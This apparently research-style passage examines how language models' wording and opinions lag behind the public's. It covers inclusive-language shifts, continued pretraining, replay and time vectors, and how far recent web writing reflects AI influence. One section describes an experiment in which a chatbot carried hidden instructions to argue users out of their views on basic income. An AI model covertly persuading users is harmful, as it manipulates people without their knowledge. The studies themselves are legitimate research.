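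Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them* reports that when Pew asked about preferences again in October 2025, 54 per cent preferred "Hispanic" for the group as a whole, 30 per cent "Latino", 1 per cent "Latinx" and 1 per cent "Latine", a newer gender-neutral form, while 14 per cent had no preference. A model that regularly wrote "Latinx" would match the habits of some journalists, academics and public figures, but not the majority preference in any of these surveys. Using the word less would bring the model closer to the preferences of most Hispanic adults, whatever the date of its training text.

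Official guidance can reverse too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on inclusive language in April 2021, after members of the public complained in June 2020 about terms such as "master/slave" in its publications. The IESG (2021), a steering group for internet standards, encouraged its contributors to follow the guidance. NIST withdrew it in 2025, probably by 27 February, when the IESG updated its link to the document. The link now leads to an archived copy.

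Much of the recommended wording survived the withdrawal. Under the heading "Plain Language", NIST still suggests "allowlist" for "whitelist" and "primary" and "secondary" for "master" and "slave". Other bodies moved the opposite way in the same year. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *IEEE Std 3400-2025* (2025) reports that the engineering association IEEE approved a standard for inclusive technical language in June. Training data containing all these documents would show no single direction of official change in 2025.

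New text can look old when it drops a word that had recently come into use. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines didn't contain the word "equity". The first two drafts of their replacement used it more than 30 times, but the final version of August 2025 dropped it, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025). A reader judging by that word alone could date the 2025 text to 2017. Some reversals are even quicker. The Department of the Air Force told staff in February 2025 to stop stating their preferred pronouns in official communications, then rescinded the order.

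### Disagreement within groups

Some choices of wording reveal little about a text's age because people writing at the same time disagree about them. Some people prefer *person-first* wording ("person with a disability"), which puts the person before the condition. Others prefer *identity-first* wording ("disabled person") because they regard disability as part of who they are. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which 87 per cent of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording. That finding may not apply to people with other disabilities.

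Paula Froke, then editor of the AP's guide, heard from people on both sides of the debate over person-first and identity-first language, one of whom told her, "Don't go telling us how to call ourselves," according to Poynter (2023). The AP recommends asking people which they prefer and, if a writer can't find out, mixing the two, according to PR Daily's *What you need to know about AP Stylebook’s updates on inclusive storytelling*. A model that wrote "disabled person" half the time could be following this advice, so its wording would be almost no evidence of when its training text was written. "Wheelchair-bound" and "handicapped" are better markers, since NIST and other guides advise replacing them.

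Hispanic adults also differ in which label they prefer. "Hispanic" is more popular overall, but 53 per cent of those with South American roots prefer "Latino" and only 31 per cent prefer "Hispanic", according to Pew Research Center. A model that always used the more popular label would therefore use the wrong one for many of the people it describes.

Programmers disagree about the terms that their industry's word lists discourage. *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts* (Tayeb and Alahmadi, 2026) analysed answers from 1,212 contributors to open-source software. On average, respondents reported little harm at work from terms such as "whitelist", "man hours" and "dummy value". Women, non-binary people and residents of the United States were more likely than others to consider the terms non-inclusive. Of all the respondents who considered them non-inclusive,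 over half thought that continued use damaged their sense of inclusion and their team's diversity. The respondents were volunteers from one occupation, but the results show that a published list can differ greatly from the average view of the people expected to follow it.

### New words with old attitudes

A model can learn a recommended phrase and keep the associations of the phrase it replaced. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, an early Google language model, in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*. They had BERT complete sentences such as "a blind person is ...", using phrases for disabled people that advocacy and professional groups recommended. They then put each of BERT's ten most likely words into the sentence "A person is ..." and had another program rate that sentence as positive or negative, so that the disability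 phrase itself could not affect the rating. For most of the phrases, BERT's words were rated negative more often than when the original sentence mentioned no disability.

The likely cause is the text around the phrases. Hutchinson and colleagues found that, in a collection of online comments, the ones mentioning mental illness were unusually likely to also mention homelessness, guns and drugs. If a developer replaced every "insane person" in a corpus with "person with a mental illness", those subjects would still surround the new phrase. But wording did affect the scores of a classifier that rates comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. Replacing a pronoun with a recommended phrase raised the score by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.057 for discouraged phrases.

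Newer models can produce similar mismatches in whole stories. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled people at work or completing a task. In one, Emily, who is blind, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. The line contains no word that would appear on a list of discouraged terms, but a third of participants judged it ableist, often because it treats an ordinary act as an achievement. The researchers kept generating stories until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in them, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-4o writes this way.

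Counting positive words wouldn't reliably reveal a model's attitudes. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 described Black women with words such as "strength" and "resilience", which sound like praise but have long served to present personal toughness as an answer to poverty and inequality. None of these studies compared models trained on text from different years, so they show that wording and attitude can differ, but not that the attitudes come from an earlier period than the wording.

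### A test with dated pairs

A researcher could estimate the date of a model's wording from pairs of older and newer terms whose use changed at known times. "Whitelist" and "allowlist" would cover 2020 and 2021, and "LGBTQ" and "LGBTQ+" would cover the period around March 2023. "Health care" and "healthcare" would be a useful control, because that change is unrelated to respect for a group. Each language needs its own pairs. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) points out that Swedish dictionaries include the gender-neutral pronoun "hen", while Spain's language academy has resisted comparable changes.

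The researcher would give the model ordinary writing tasks that call for one of the terms but contain neither, such as a news report or a set of software instructions. For each pair,

newer share = uses of the newer term / uses of either term

The researcher would calculate the same share for human writing of the same kind from each year. Style guides help to choose the pairs, but the comparison should use what people actually wrote. The model's wording date is then the year with the smallest

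distance = sum over pairs of (model's share − human share that year)²

These percentages are invented:

| Type of pair | People, 2019 | People, 2022 | People, 2025 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer term for a group spreads steadily | 10 | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| Newer term for a group spreads, then retreats | 5 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Neutral spelling change | 30 | 40 | 60 | 58 |

For the two pairs about groups, the distance is 2,925 for 2019, 50 for 2022 and 1,250 for 2025, so the model's wording matches 2022 best. Its neutral spelling matches 2025. This would suggest that something specific to words for people, perhaps a set of example answers from 2022, was keeping those words more dated than the rest of the model's language. If the researcher had used only the term whose use later declined, and the model had chosen it 8 per cent of the time, 2019 and 2025 would have matched almost equally well.

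The precision of the date estimate depends on how fast usage is changing. If the model uses one term or the other 400 times, a share of 55 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 points. The steadily spreading term gains 10 points a year after 2022, so that margin equals about six months either way. For the software terms, whose rate has barely changed since 2021, the same margin could span several years.

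Someone must also check the context of each use. NIST leaves "master" and "slave" unchanged in a sentence about Bluetooth because the words come from an outside specification. A model quoting an old document should also keep the document's wording.

Asking a model which term it prefers would not be a good substitute for counting the terms it uses. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) found that models' stated preferences about gendered language were inconsistent with the words they used. Similarly, the year a model states can differ from the year its verb tenses imply. Researchers also should not rely on a model to date the changes, because models tend to treat words that are offensive now as if they had always been offensive, according to *HALTT*.

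Attitudes need to be measured separately from vocabulary. The researcher could ask the model for stories about a blind accountant and a sighted one, remove any words that reveal which is which, and have disabled readers judge whether each story treats routine work as remarkable. Taking both measurements before and after post-training would show what each stage had changed. If the tuned model used newer terms than its base model but still wrote about the blind accountant's ordinary day as a triumph, post-training would have updated its vocabulary but not that attitude.

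## Updating a model with a small body of recent human writing

A developer with an outdated model can train it further on recent text instead of building a new one. *Continued pretraining* builds on what the model has already learned by training it to predict the next word in newer text. A *human-only refresh* repeats this at intervals, using only text known or believed to be written by people. Most tests of continued pretraining have measured factual knowledge and skills, but a few have also measured opinions.

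### The steps of an update

The developer first has to choose the text, and much of the writing in a recent web crawl may be old. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with educational web pages from crawls made after each model's knowledge cutoff. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in those crawls had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The other pages had been crawled before and may not have changed since, so a developer who wants recent opinions has to check when each page was written. Thomas and colleagues found that updating on five-year-old scientific papers always worked less well than updating on current ones. The newest year was always the best choice for biomedical papers, but it was best in only 12 of 18 comparisons for preprints in other fields.

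A model trained only on new text gradually gets worse at older text, so developers mix in some of the old text, a practice called *replay*. Li and colleagues trained a model on web pages from May 2013, then updated it with each of the next 113 monthly collections, using about 2.9 billion tokens each time. The table shows the percentage by which its perplexity was higher or lower than that of a model trained from scratch on everything up to July 2024. Lower perplexity is better.

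| Training text | Web pages from earlier months | Web pages from the current month | Current PyTorch documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Half new, half old | +0.7 | +0.7 | +3.3 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | +0.1 | +4.5 | +12.6 |
| A new model every two years | −0.3 | +3.8 | +5.9 |

Replaying old text nearly eliminated forgetting of general web pages, but it slowed learning about PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library. It would probably also slow learning of opinions that have shifted since the cutoff, because the replayed text still expresses the old view.

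Some newer replay methods could make this worse. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, gave each old passage a priority:

priority = current prediction error − prediction error before the update

The method replays the passages that the model is forgetting fastest. In a test adapting a 12-billion-parameter model to legal text, this reduced forgetting by 43 per cent compared with a fixed 10 per cent share of replay, for the same amount of legal learning. But a model that has learned that a view is now less common will also become worse at predicting old passages that defend it. The method would treat this as forgetting and replay those passages.

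It may be safer to replay material that doesn't date, such as mathematics, but a model can forget the past if the replayed text leaves it out. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a model updated on changing facts lost about 25 per cent of its correct answers about past years when the facts in question were missing from the replayed text. A refreshed model could similarly get worse at describing what people thought in 2022.

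The developer must also set the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The model learns little if the rate is too low and overwrites earlier learning if it is too high. For monthly updates without replay, Li and colleagues got the best results with a peak rate 30 times lower than in the original training. Öncel and colleagues found that a small model, Gemma 3 1B, learned recent news best at a rate of 0.00003. At ten times that rate, its answers about news got much worse, although its scores on general tests kept rising. A developer who tuned the rate on general tests alone could therefore damage the knowledge the update was meant to improve.

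Finally, the developer repeats post-training, because the update normally starts from the base model.

### Cost and forgetting

Updating a model takes much less computation than retraining it. Li and colleagues' monthly updates used 440 billion tokens in total, including the original training, which is 2.6 times less than the 1.16 trillion they used to train seven models from scratch. When half the data in each update was replayed older text, the updated models did about as well as the retrained ones on general web text. The retrained models still did better on some subjects, including the documentation of NumPy, an older programming library.

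Öncel and colleagues used updates of 6 billion tokens and tested the models on questions generated from daily news. Scores on events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose for five of the six, probably because the new crawls contained so many old pages. Every model's average on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Using 40 billion tokens of less carefully selected text made no difference for two of the three models they compared.

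These averages hide a lot of forgetting. After its update, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from wrong to right on 25 per cent of the true-or-false questions about later events, but from right to wrong on 13 per cent. Across all the team's runs, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. If opinions behave the same way, an update could bring a model closer to the public on average while moving it further away on many individual questions. A developer would need to check the questions separately, including ones on which public opinion has not changed.

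### One week of coronavirus news

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, tested whether a small update changes opinions as well as facts. They started with BERT, whose training text, Wikipedia and books, contained nothing about COVID-19. For each of four outlets (CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* and NPR), they trained a copy on one week of the outlet's online coronavirus coverage, which averaged 384 articles, or about 12,600 sentences. They then compared each copy's answers with those of people who named that outlet as their main news source in Pew surveys from March to June 2020, using articles from the week before each survey.

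BERT fills in missing words, so the researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a gap. One said that requiring most businesses to close was "____" to address the outbreak, with "necessary" and "unnecessary" as the possible answers. They scored each answer as

score = probability after training on the outlet / probability before

and added up the probabilities of synonyms, so that "required" counted towards "necessary". A score above 1 means that the week's news made the answer more likely.

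The correlation between these scores and the shares of respondents choosing each answer was 0.458 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.350 to 0.553). For BERT without the news, it was 0.274 (0.151 to 0.388), so the intervals overlap slightly. The unadapted model was also scored differently, using only the probability of the word. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dividing by the earlier probability, which removes the advantage of common words. Without synonyms, the adapted models' correlation was only 0.190, so the result depends heavily on how one reads an answer from the model.

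Still, training on just a few hundred articles changed the model's answers in ways that helped predict real people's views. As the researchers trained new copies on successive weeks of *The New York Times*, the predicted share of its readers who considered the virus a minor threat fell from about 45 per cent in late January 2020 to about 25 per cent over the next few months, in line with the surveys.

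The choice of outlet affected the direction of the change. The copy trained on Fox News gave a higher estimate than the copy trained on CNN of how many people would call the virus a minor threat. Among the sentences closest in meaning to that claim, more of those from Fox agreed with it. Updates on the two outlets would have been equally recent but would have moved the model towards the views of different audiences.

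Coronavirus was an unusually easy subject for such an update, because BERT had not been trained on earlier coverage that the update would have to override, and the public had few settled opinions. Chu and colleagues also tried 24 months of surveys on consumer confidence, where the overall correlation was only 0.104. The correlation was 0.376 for questions about how the national economy had been doing, but negative for questions about people's own past finances, about which news coverage reveals little. Views on abortion or marriage, which people have argued about for decades, may be harder to move than views on a new virus. The researchers also stress that the experiment does not show the news caused the audiences' opinions.

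### Further tests on opinions

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closer to testing long-standing political views. They further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then tested the models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. The largest shift they highlight was in RoBERTa, whose social score moved in the liberal direction from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training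 on news. Training on more text, or making more passes through it, did not push the model to the extremes.

They also split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. This is close to a test of updating a model with recent writing, because the source stays the same and the period changes. Most models trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre, but the effect varied by source. On economic questions, later posts from right-leaning parts of Reddit left RoBERTa further to the left than earlier posts from the same places.

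Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, found that language models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. They then trained models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia version of 52,304 articles that appear in both encyclopedias, which kept the subject matter constant. Grokipedia is written by xAI's Grok. Changing the political source material could largely erase the difference in receptiveness or reverse it. Two updates covering the same subjects can therefore have quite different political effects.

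In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) trained a separate *adapter* for each week from November 2019 to June 2020 on tweets by 21,576 British users. An adapter is a small set of additional numbers that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original model intact. They attached each adapter to Llama 3 and prompted the model with YouGov's weekly question about people's mood. The model's answers rose and fell with the survey results for several emotions, including fear, sadness and happiness, but moved in the opposite direction for optimism. A conventional program that classified the same tweets showed the same reversal, so the problem probably lay in what people tweet.

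The team also tried questions about the National Health Service, Boris Johnson and the government's record, and judged the method successful on those too. For the first two, they had only nine monthly polls to compare against. They also rescaled the trends and compared their shapes, which would not show whether the model had the right level of support. A model could overstate Johnson's popularity by 20 points throughout and still follow its fall week by week.

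In a separate test, the researchers trained adapters on 1,163 tweets in varying mixtures of happy and sad, and the model's probability of answering "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets. In the main experiment, training longer and at a higher learning rate made the model better at predicting tweets but worse at matching the surveys, so a developer who stopped training when prediction error was lowest would not have chosen the version that best matched the surveys.

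This method could let researchers run the two-cutoff experiment with less computing, by training a 2021 adapter and a 2025 adapter for one model instead of training two separate models. The 2021 adapter is necessary because any further training on news or tweets can change a model's answers, whatever the date of the text. Ahnert and colleagues trained each adapter in about 20 minutes on two processors.

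### Tuning to a year and adding time vectors

A developer can also fine-tune a model towards a particular year, as Zhao and colleagues did with Llama 2 for 2022. Another version of their method trained the model to give the latest answer it had learned when it had not learned the current one.

Tuning a model to a particular year should suit opinions when the model has already learned the competing views. A model trained on text up to 2021 has no information about who won a later election, but it has learned arguments for and against same-sex marriage, so training on answers from 2025 would only need to change how often it gives each. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on facts, and it could not supply views on a subject that people were not yet discussing by 2021.

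*Time vectors* make similar changes by arithmetic. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained copies of T5, a Google model, on text from single years and subtracted the original model's numbers:

time vector for a year = numbers after training on that year − original numbers

Adding the vector back gives the model for that year. Vectors for neighbouring years were more alike than those for distant years, and averaging two of them produced a model better suited to the years between. At identifying a politician's party from a tweet, a model trained on the first year scored 0.69 on the years between, and one trained on the last year scored 0.70. Their average scored 0.78, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the same year as the tweets. Part of that gain may come from the balance of parties in the data rather than from language.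 If the balance of Republican and Democratic tweets reversed over the period, as it did in Luu and colleagues' version of the data, averaging the two models would also average their biases towards the party that was more common in their training data.

The researchers also tried to adapt a party classifier to later years without new labels. They started with the vector for a 2015 classifier, added the vector for unlabelled tweets from a later year, and subtracted the one for unlabelled tweets from 2015. This improved the larger model's scores on later years, but they tried many weightings and reported the best for each year. Enlarging the 2015 classifier's vector without using any newer text could also improve the scores, so it is unclear how much the new tweets contributed. For a value refresh, averaging is more promising than extrapolation, which would assume that opinion keeps moving in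 the same direction.

### Why 0.1 per cent of the text can matter

Suppose a developer has a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of older text and collects 10 billion tokens of recent human writing each year. The new text's share of the total is

10 billion / (10 trillion + 10 billion) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Even ten years of new text would make up only about 1 per cent of the total. If the developer mixed one year's text evenly into the old and trained a new model, the new text would have very little influence. For example, if 71 per cent of the relevant passages in the old text supported same-sex marriage, compared with 65 per cent in the new, the combined figure would be 70.99 per cent. To make one year's text a fifth of the total, the developer would have to repeat it 250 times.

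In continued pretraining, the new text comes last and makes up a much larger share of the training data at that stage. With half replay, the update uses 20 billion tokens, 0.2 per cent of the original amount, split evenly between new text and replayed original text. If the model's answers followed the mixture in that final stage, support would be 68 per cent. Real models do not average text so exactly, and a low learning rate would leave support closer to 71 per cent.

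Some direct evidence suggests that text seen late in training has a large effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding this text near the end of training changed the base model's behaviour more than spreading it throughout, even when it was added only in the last 1 per cent of training. The advantage was less clear after post-training. Models that had received text about well-behaved AI throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for those that received it at the end. OLMo 2 also suggests that order matters, since its small second pretraining stage moved the year implied by its verb tenses forward by two years. Chu and colleagues' articles also had a large effect for their number, partly because BERT was trained on them 20 times with no older text mixed in.

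### How often to refresh, and with whose writing

How often a refresh is needed depends on how much each one changes the model. Suppose opinion drifts by 0.6 points a year, and each yearly refresh closes a fraction f of the gap between the model and the public. The gap remaining just after a refresh eventually settles at

0.6 × (1 − f) / f

If each yearly update closes half the gap between the model and the public, the model stays 0.6 points behind after each update. If each update closes only a tenth of the gap, the model stays 5.4 points behind, the same gap it would have if it had once matched the public exactly and then gone nine years without an update. A strong update every few years would keep the model closer to the public than a weak one every year.

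Yearly updates would be frequent enough for most moral questions, because opinion typically moves only a point or two a year. They might not be for immigration. A model that matched public opinion perfectly in 2024 would, a year later, have overstated the share of Americans who wanted less immigration by 25 points. The developer could update more often, or blend several years' text for subjects where opinion swings. Frequent updates need not take much computing. In two models that Öncel and colleagues checked, performance levelled off within the first third of the run, and they recommend short, repeated updates.

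The choice of writers can matter more than the timing. For example, 87 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans support same-sex marriage. If each group's writing matched its poll answers, a refresh drawn equally from both groups would show 62 per cent support, while one drawn 70 per cent from Democrats would show 72 per cent. That 10-point difference is larger than the national change since 2022. If the mix of sources changed between refreshes, the model could appear to follow a shift in public opinion that had not happened.

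Whoever selects the text has some control over the model's politics, even if every document is recent and written by a person. A developer could limit this control by publishing the list of sources, keeping their proportions fixed between updates, and comparing the result with surveys of different groups. Fixed proportions would make changes easier to interpret but would also preserve any bias in the first selection. Surveys can help correct the proportions, but they cannot replace missing text from people who rarely write.

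A developer could train each update as an adapter, which leaves the pre-2022 base model intact, and remove any update that turned out to be skewed. Öncel and colleagues found that a sufficiently large adapter absorbed new facts about as well as retraining the whole model did. The adapter saved no time but needed less memory.

### Whether later post-training erases the update

Models seem to retain new facts fairly well through post-training. Öncel and colleagues applied the same supervised fine-tuning to updated and original versions of two models, and the updated versions still had more knowledge of recent events. Preference optimisation with DPO then improved the updated OLMo 2 but slightly weakened the updated Llama 3.1. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model before fine-tuning.

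Values may be more fragile because post-training examples often express them. Related studies train models on documents meant to teach values, between pretraining and post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews the mixed results. In some studies the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason.

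Whether a refresh survives later training probably depends on what the later examples contain and on the training method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning reset a party preference more readily than DPO, which needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing party to bring a strong preference back to even. By analogy, fine-tuning on opinionated examples from 2023 could undo a refresh with text from 2025, while later preference training might leave more of it in place. In the same experiments, preferences were less stable under pressure, such as a prompt urging a different answer, when later training had reversed the model's first preference. An updated opinion might therefore be easier to change than an original one.

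Removing opinion questions from the later examples would not be a complete safeguard. Liu and colleagues used models with a party preference to write training answers for smaller models, which picked up the preference even though the examples contained no explicit opinion questions. An older chatbot used to write fine-tuning examples could pass on its views in the same way, through answers about cooking or arithmetic. A developer who refreshed the base model would then also have to replace those examples, or at least survey the model again after fine-tuning.

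## Whether recent human writing is free of AI influence

Refreshing a model with human writing is meant to add people's new views without adding an AI's. This fails if those people took their views from AI. AI can influence recent writing in three ways: people publish AI text as their own, have AI edit what they wrote, or write unaided but use words or opinions they picked up from chatbots.

Suppose a newspaper prints three letters about a new housing estate. A chatbot wrote the first from a one-line request and polished the second. The third writer typed the letter alone, after spending an evening discussing the estate with a chatbot. With a perfect record of how each letter was written, a model developer could exclude the first from training data and, if the record covered editing, the second. The record would give no reason to exclude the third, even though the chatbot may have influenced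 what its author wrote.

### How much public writing AI produces

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33 per cent for English-only pages, 17 per cent for pages with no English, and about 6 per cent for .gov and .edu sites.

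They ran a detector called Open Pangram on every page and a second detector on the English ones. In tests on documents of known origin, Open Pangram caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-written English texts but only 36 per cent of those in other languages. To measure false alarms, the researchers used pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. The correction for these errors rests on a simple relation:

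share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If the true share is 33 per cent, the English rates imply that about 27 per cent of pages would be flagged (0.33 × 0.72 + 0.67 × 0.045). The full model estimates the true share from the flags, using separate error rates for different kinds of page.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI on only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Its cut-off wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, and the study did not correct for AI pages that the detector missed. Both studies could be right about the same pages only if the detector caught about 28 per cent of the AI pages in the Pew Research Center sample. That seems low, because Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial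 detector and got similar totals. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which may explain part of the gap. On present evidence, AI has written or edited between a tenth and a third of English-language pages.

Refreshing a model's training data adds new pages, which are more likely to contain AI-written text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15 per cent of all pages carry a date. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new online articles and that this share had been roughly level since January 2025.

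Newspapers use less AI text, but it is more common in opinion pieces, which matter most for values. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram to check 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged about 9 per cent as partly or fully AI-generated. Opinion pieces in *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5 per cent of the authors had not disclosed any AI use. Probably few of the flagged articles were false alarms. When Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial Pangram detector on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, it flagged two.

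Filtering would reduce the share of AI text in a refresh but not eliminate it. If AI wrote or edited 33 per cent of a batch of English pages and the developer removed every page that Open Pangram flagged, about 13 per cent of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. The commercial detector missed about 13 per cent of AI texts on one benchmark, so filtering with it would leave AI text in about 6 per cent of the remaining pages. Both figures could be too low, because much of the benchmark text came from 2023 models and newer models may be harder to detect. A developer could instead use only .gov and .edu pages, but these contain few opinions from ordinary people.

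### What AI editing does to an opinion

People can approve an AI-edited text that gives readers a false impression of their views. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Writers changed the AI version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time.

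About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped with. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions and the writers 7.8 points more confident. The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. These effects were weaker but still present when the AI had only improved or rewritten a full paragraph. In a follow-up, warning writers about the distortions did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

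A model updated on recent text written with AI help could learn that people hold their opinions more confidently, and differ less, than they really do, even if nobody had changed their mind. A label certifying a human author's approval of the text would not prevent this.

AI assistance may also affect which ideas a writer considers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on logs from 1,291 sessions with a deliberately opinionated assistant. It points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to suggest.

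### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

AI's influence on people is easier to isolate in speech than in writing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a spontaneous conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyses 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted talk. For each word that ChatGPT favours, it estimates how often people would have used the word if ChatGPT had not been released, based on other words whose use had followed the same path before the release.

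Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44 per cent higher than this estimate (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63). Use went up for 28 of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most. But use of "delve" was only 9 per cent above the estimate in a general sample of podcasts, and slightly below it in sports podcasts.

People then used "delve" less as they came to recognise it as a sign of AI. By the end of the data, its use was 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in the general sample, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Someone who avoids a word because chatbots use it has also been influenced by chatbots, so the decline did not return speech to what it would have been without them.

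In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The delay was short, but the result shows that people can pick up a chatbot's wording without copying its text.

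Written language has changed in the same direction. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of chatbots became more common in news writing in most of the languages after ChatGPT's release, while matched comparison words did not. This could reflect AI-written articles, journalists who have picked up the words, or both. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, notes that once such words enter speech, a paper can contain them without any AI-written text. A filter based on these words would therefore discard some unaided human writing. It would also miss text from newer models whose vocabulary has changed, such as GPT-5, which uses "delve" much less than earlier models did.

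### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

People can pick up words like "delve" from AI without changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured AI's effect on opinions by having AI models and skilled human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters and 7 for professional canvassers. When the researchers limited an AI model to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI.

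Among the 2,782 participants whom the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

Those participants had agreed to a conversation about policy, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of the voters, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month had moved about 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued (−1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

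One reason for the difference is that 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even those who did hear the argument changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained case. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

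Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that one conversation has only a small lasting effect, so a large shift in public opinion would require many such conversations. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that people seldom have them in ordinary use. Moral subjects may come up even less often than economic ones. On their platform, abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent.

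Neither experiment tested the influence that matters most for a refresh: a slight, perhaps unintended lean that pushes everyone the same way on many subjects for years. Velez and colleagues' chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so its effects on the national average would partly have cancelled out. A change of 1 point in eight weeks also may not be negligible, since American opinion on a typical moral question drifts only a point or two a year. If that change recurred every eight weeks, it would total 6.5 points a year, although the flat weekly results are evidence against that.

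### Choosing how fresh the text should be

Models trained on more recent text have less stale values, but those values may contain more AI influence. Suppose public opinion has moved 6 points since the old text ended, and AI caused 1 of those points. The old text is then 5 points from where public opinion would be without AI, and new text is 1 point away. If AI caused 5 of the 6 points, the old text is closer. When AI and other causes push opinion in the same direction, training on newer text brings the model closer to AI-free opinion as long as AI caused less than half the change.

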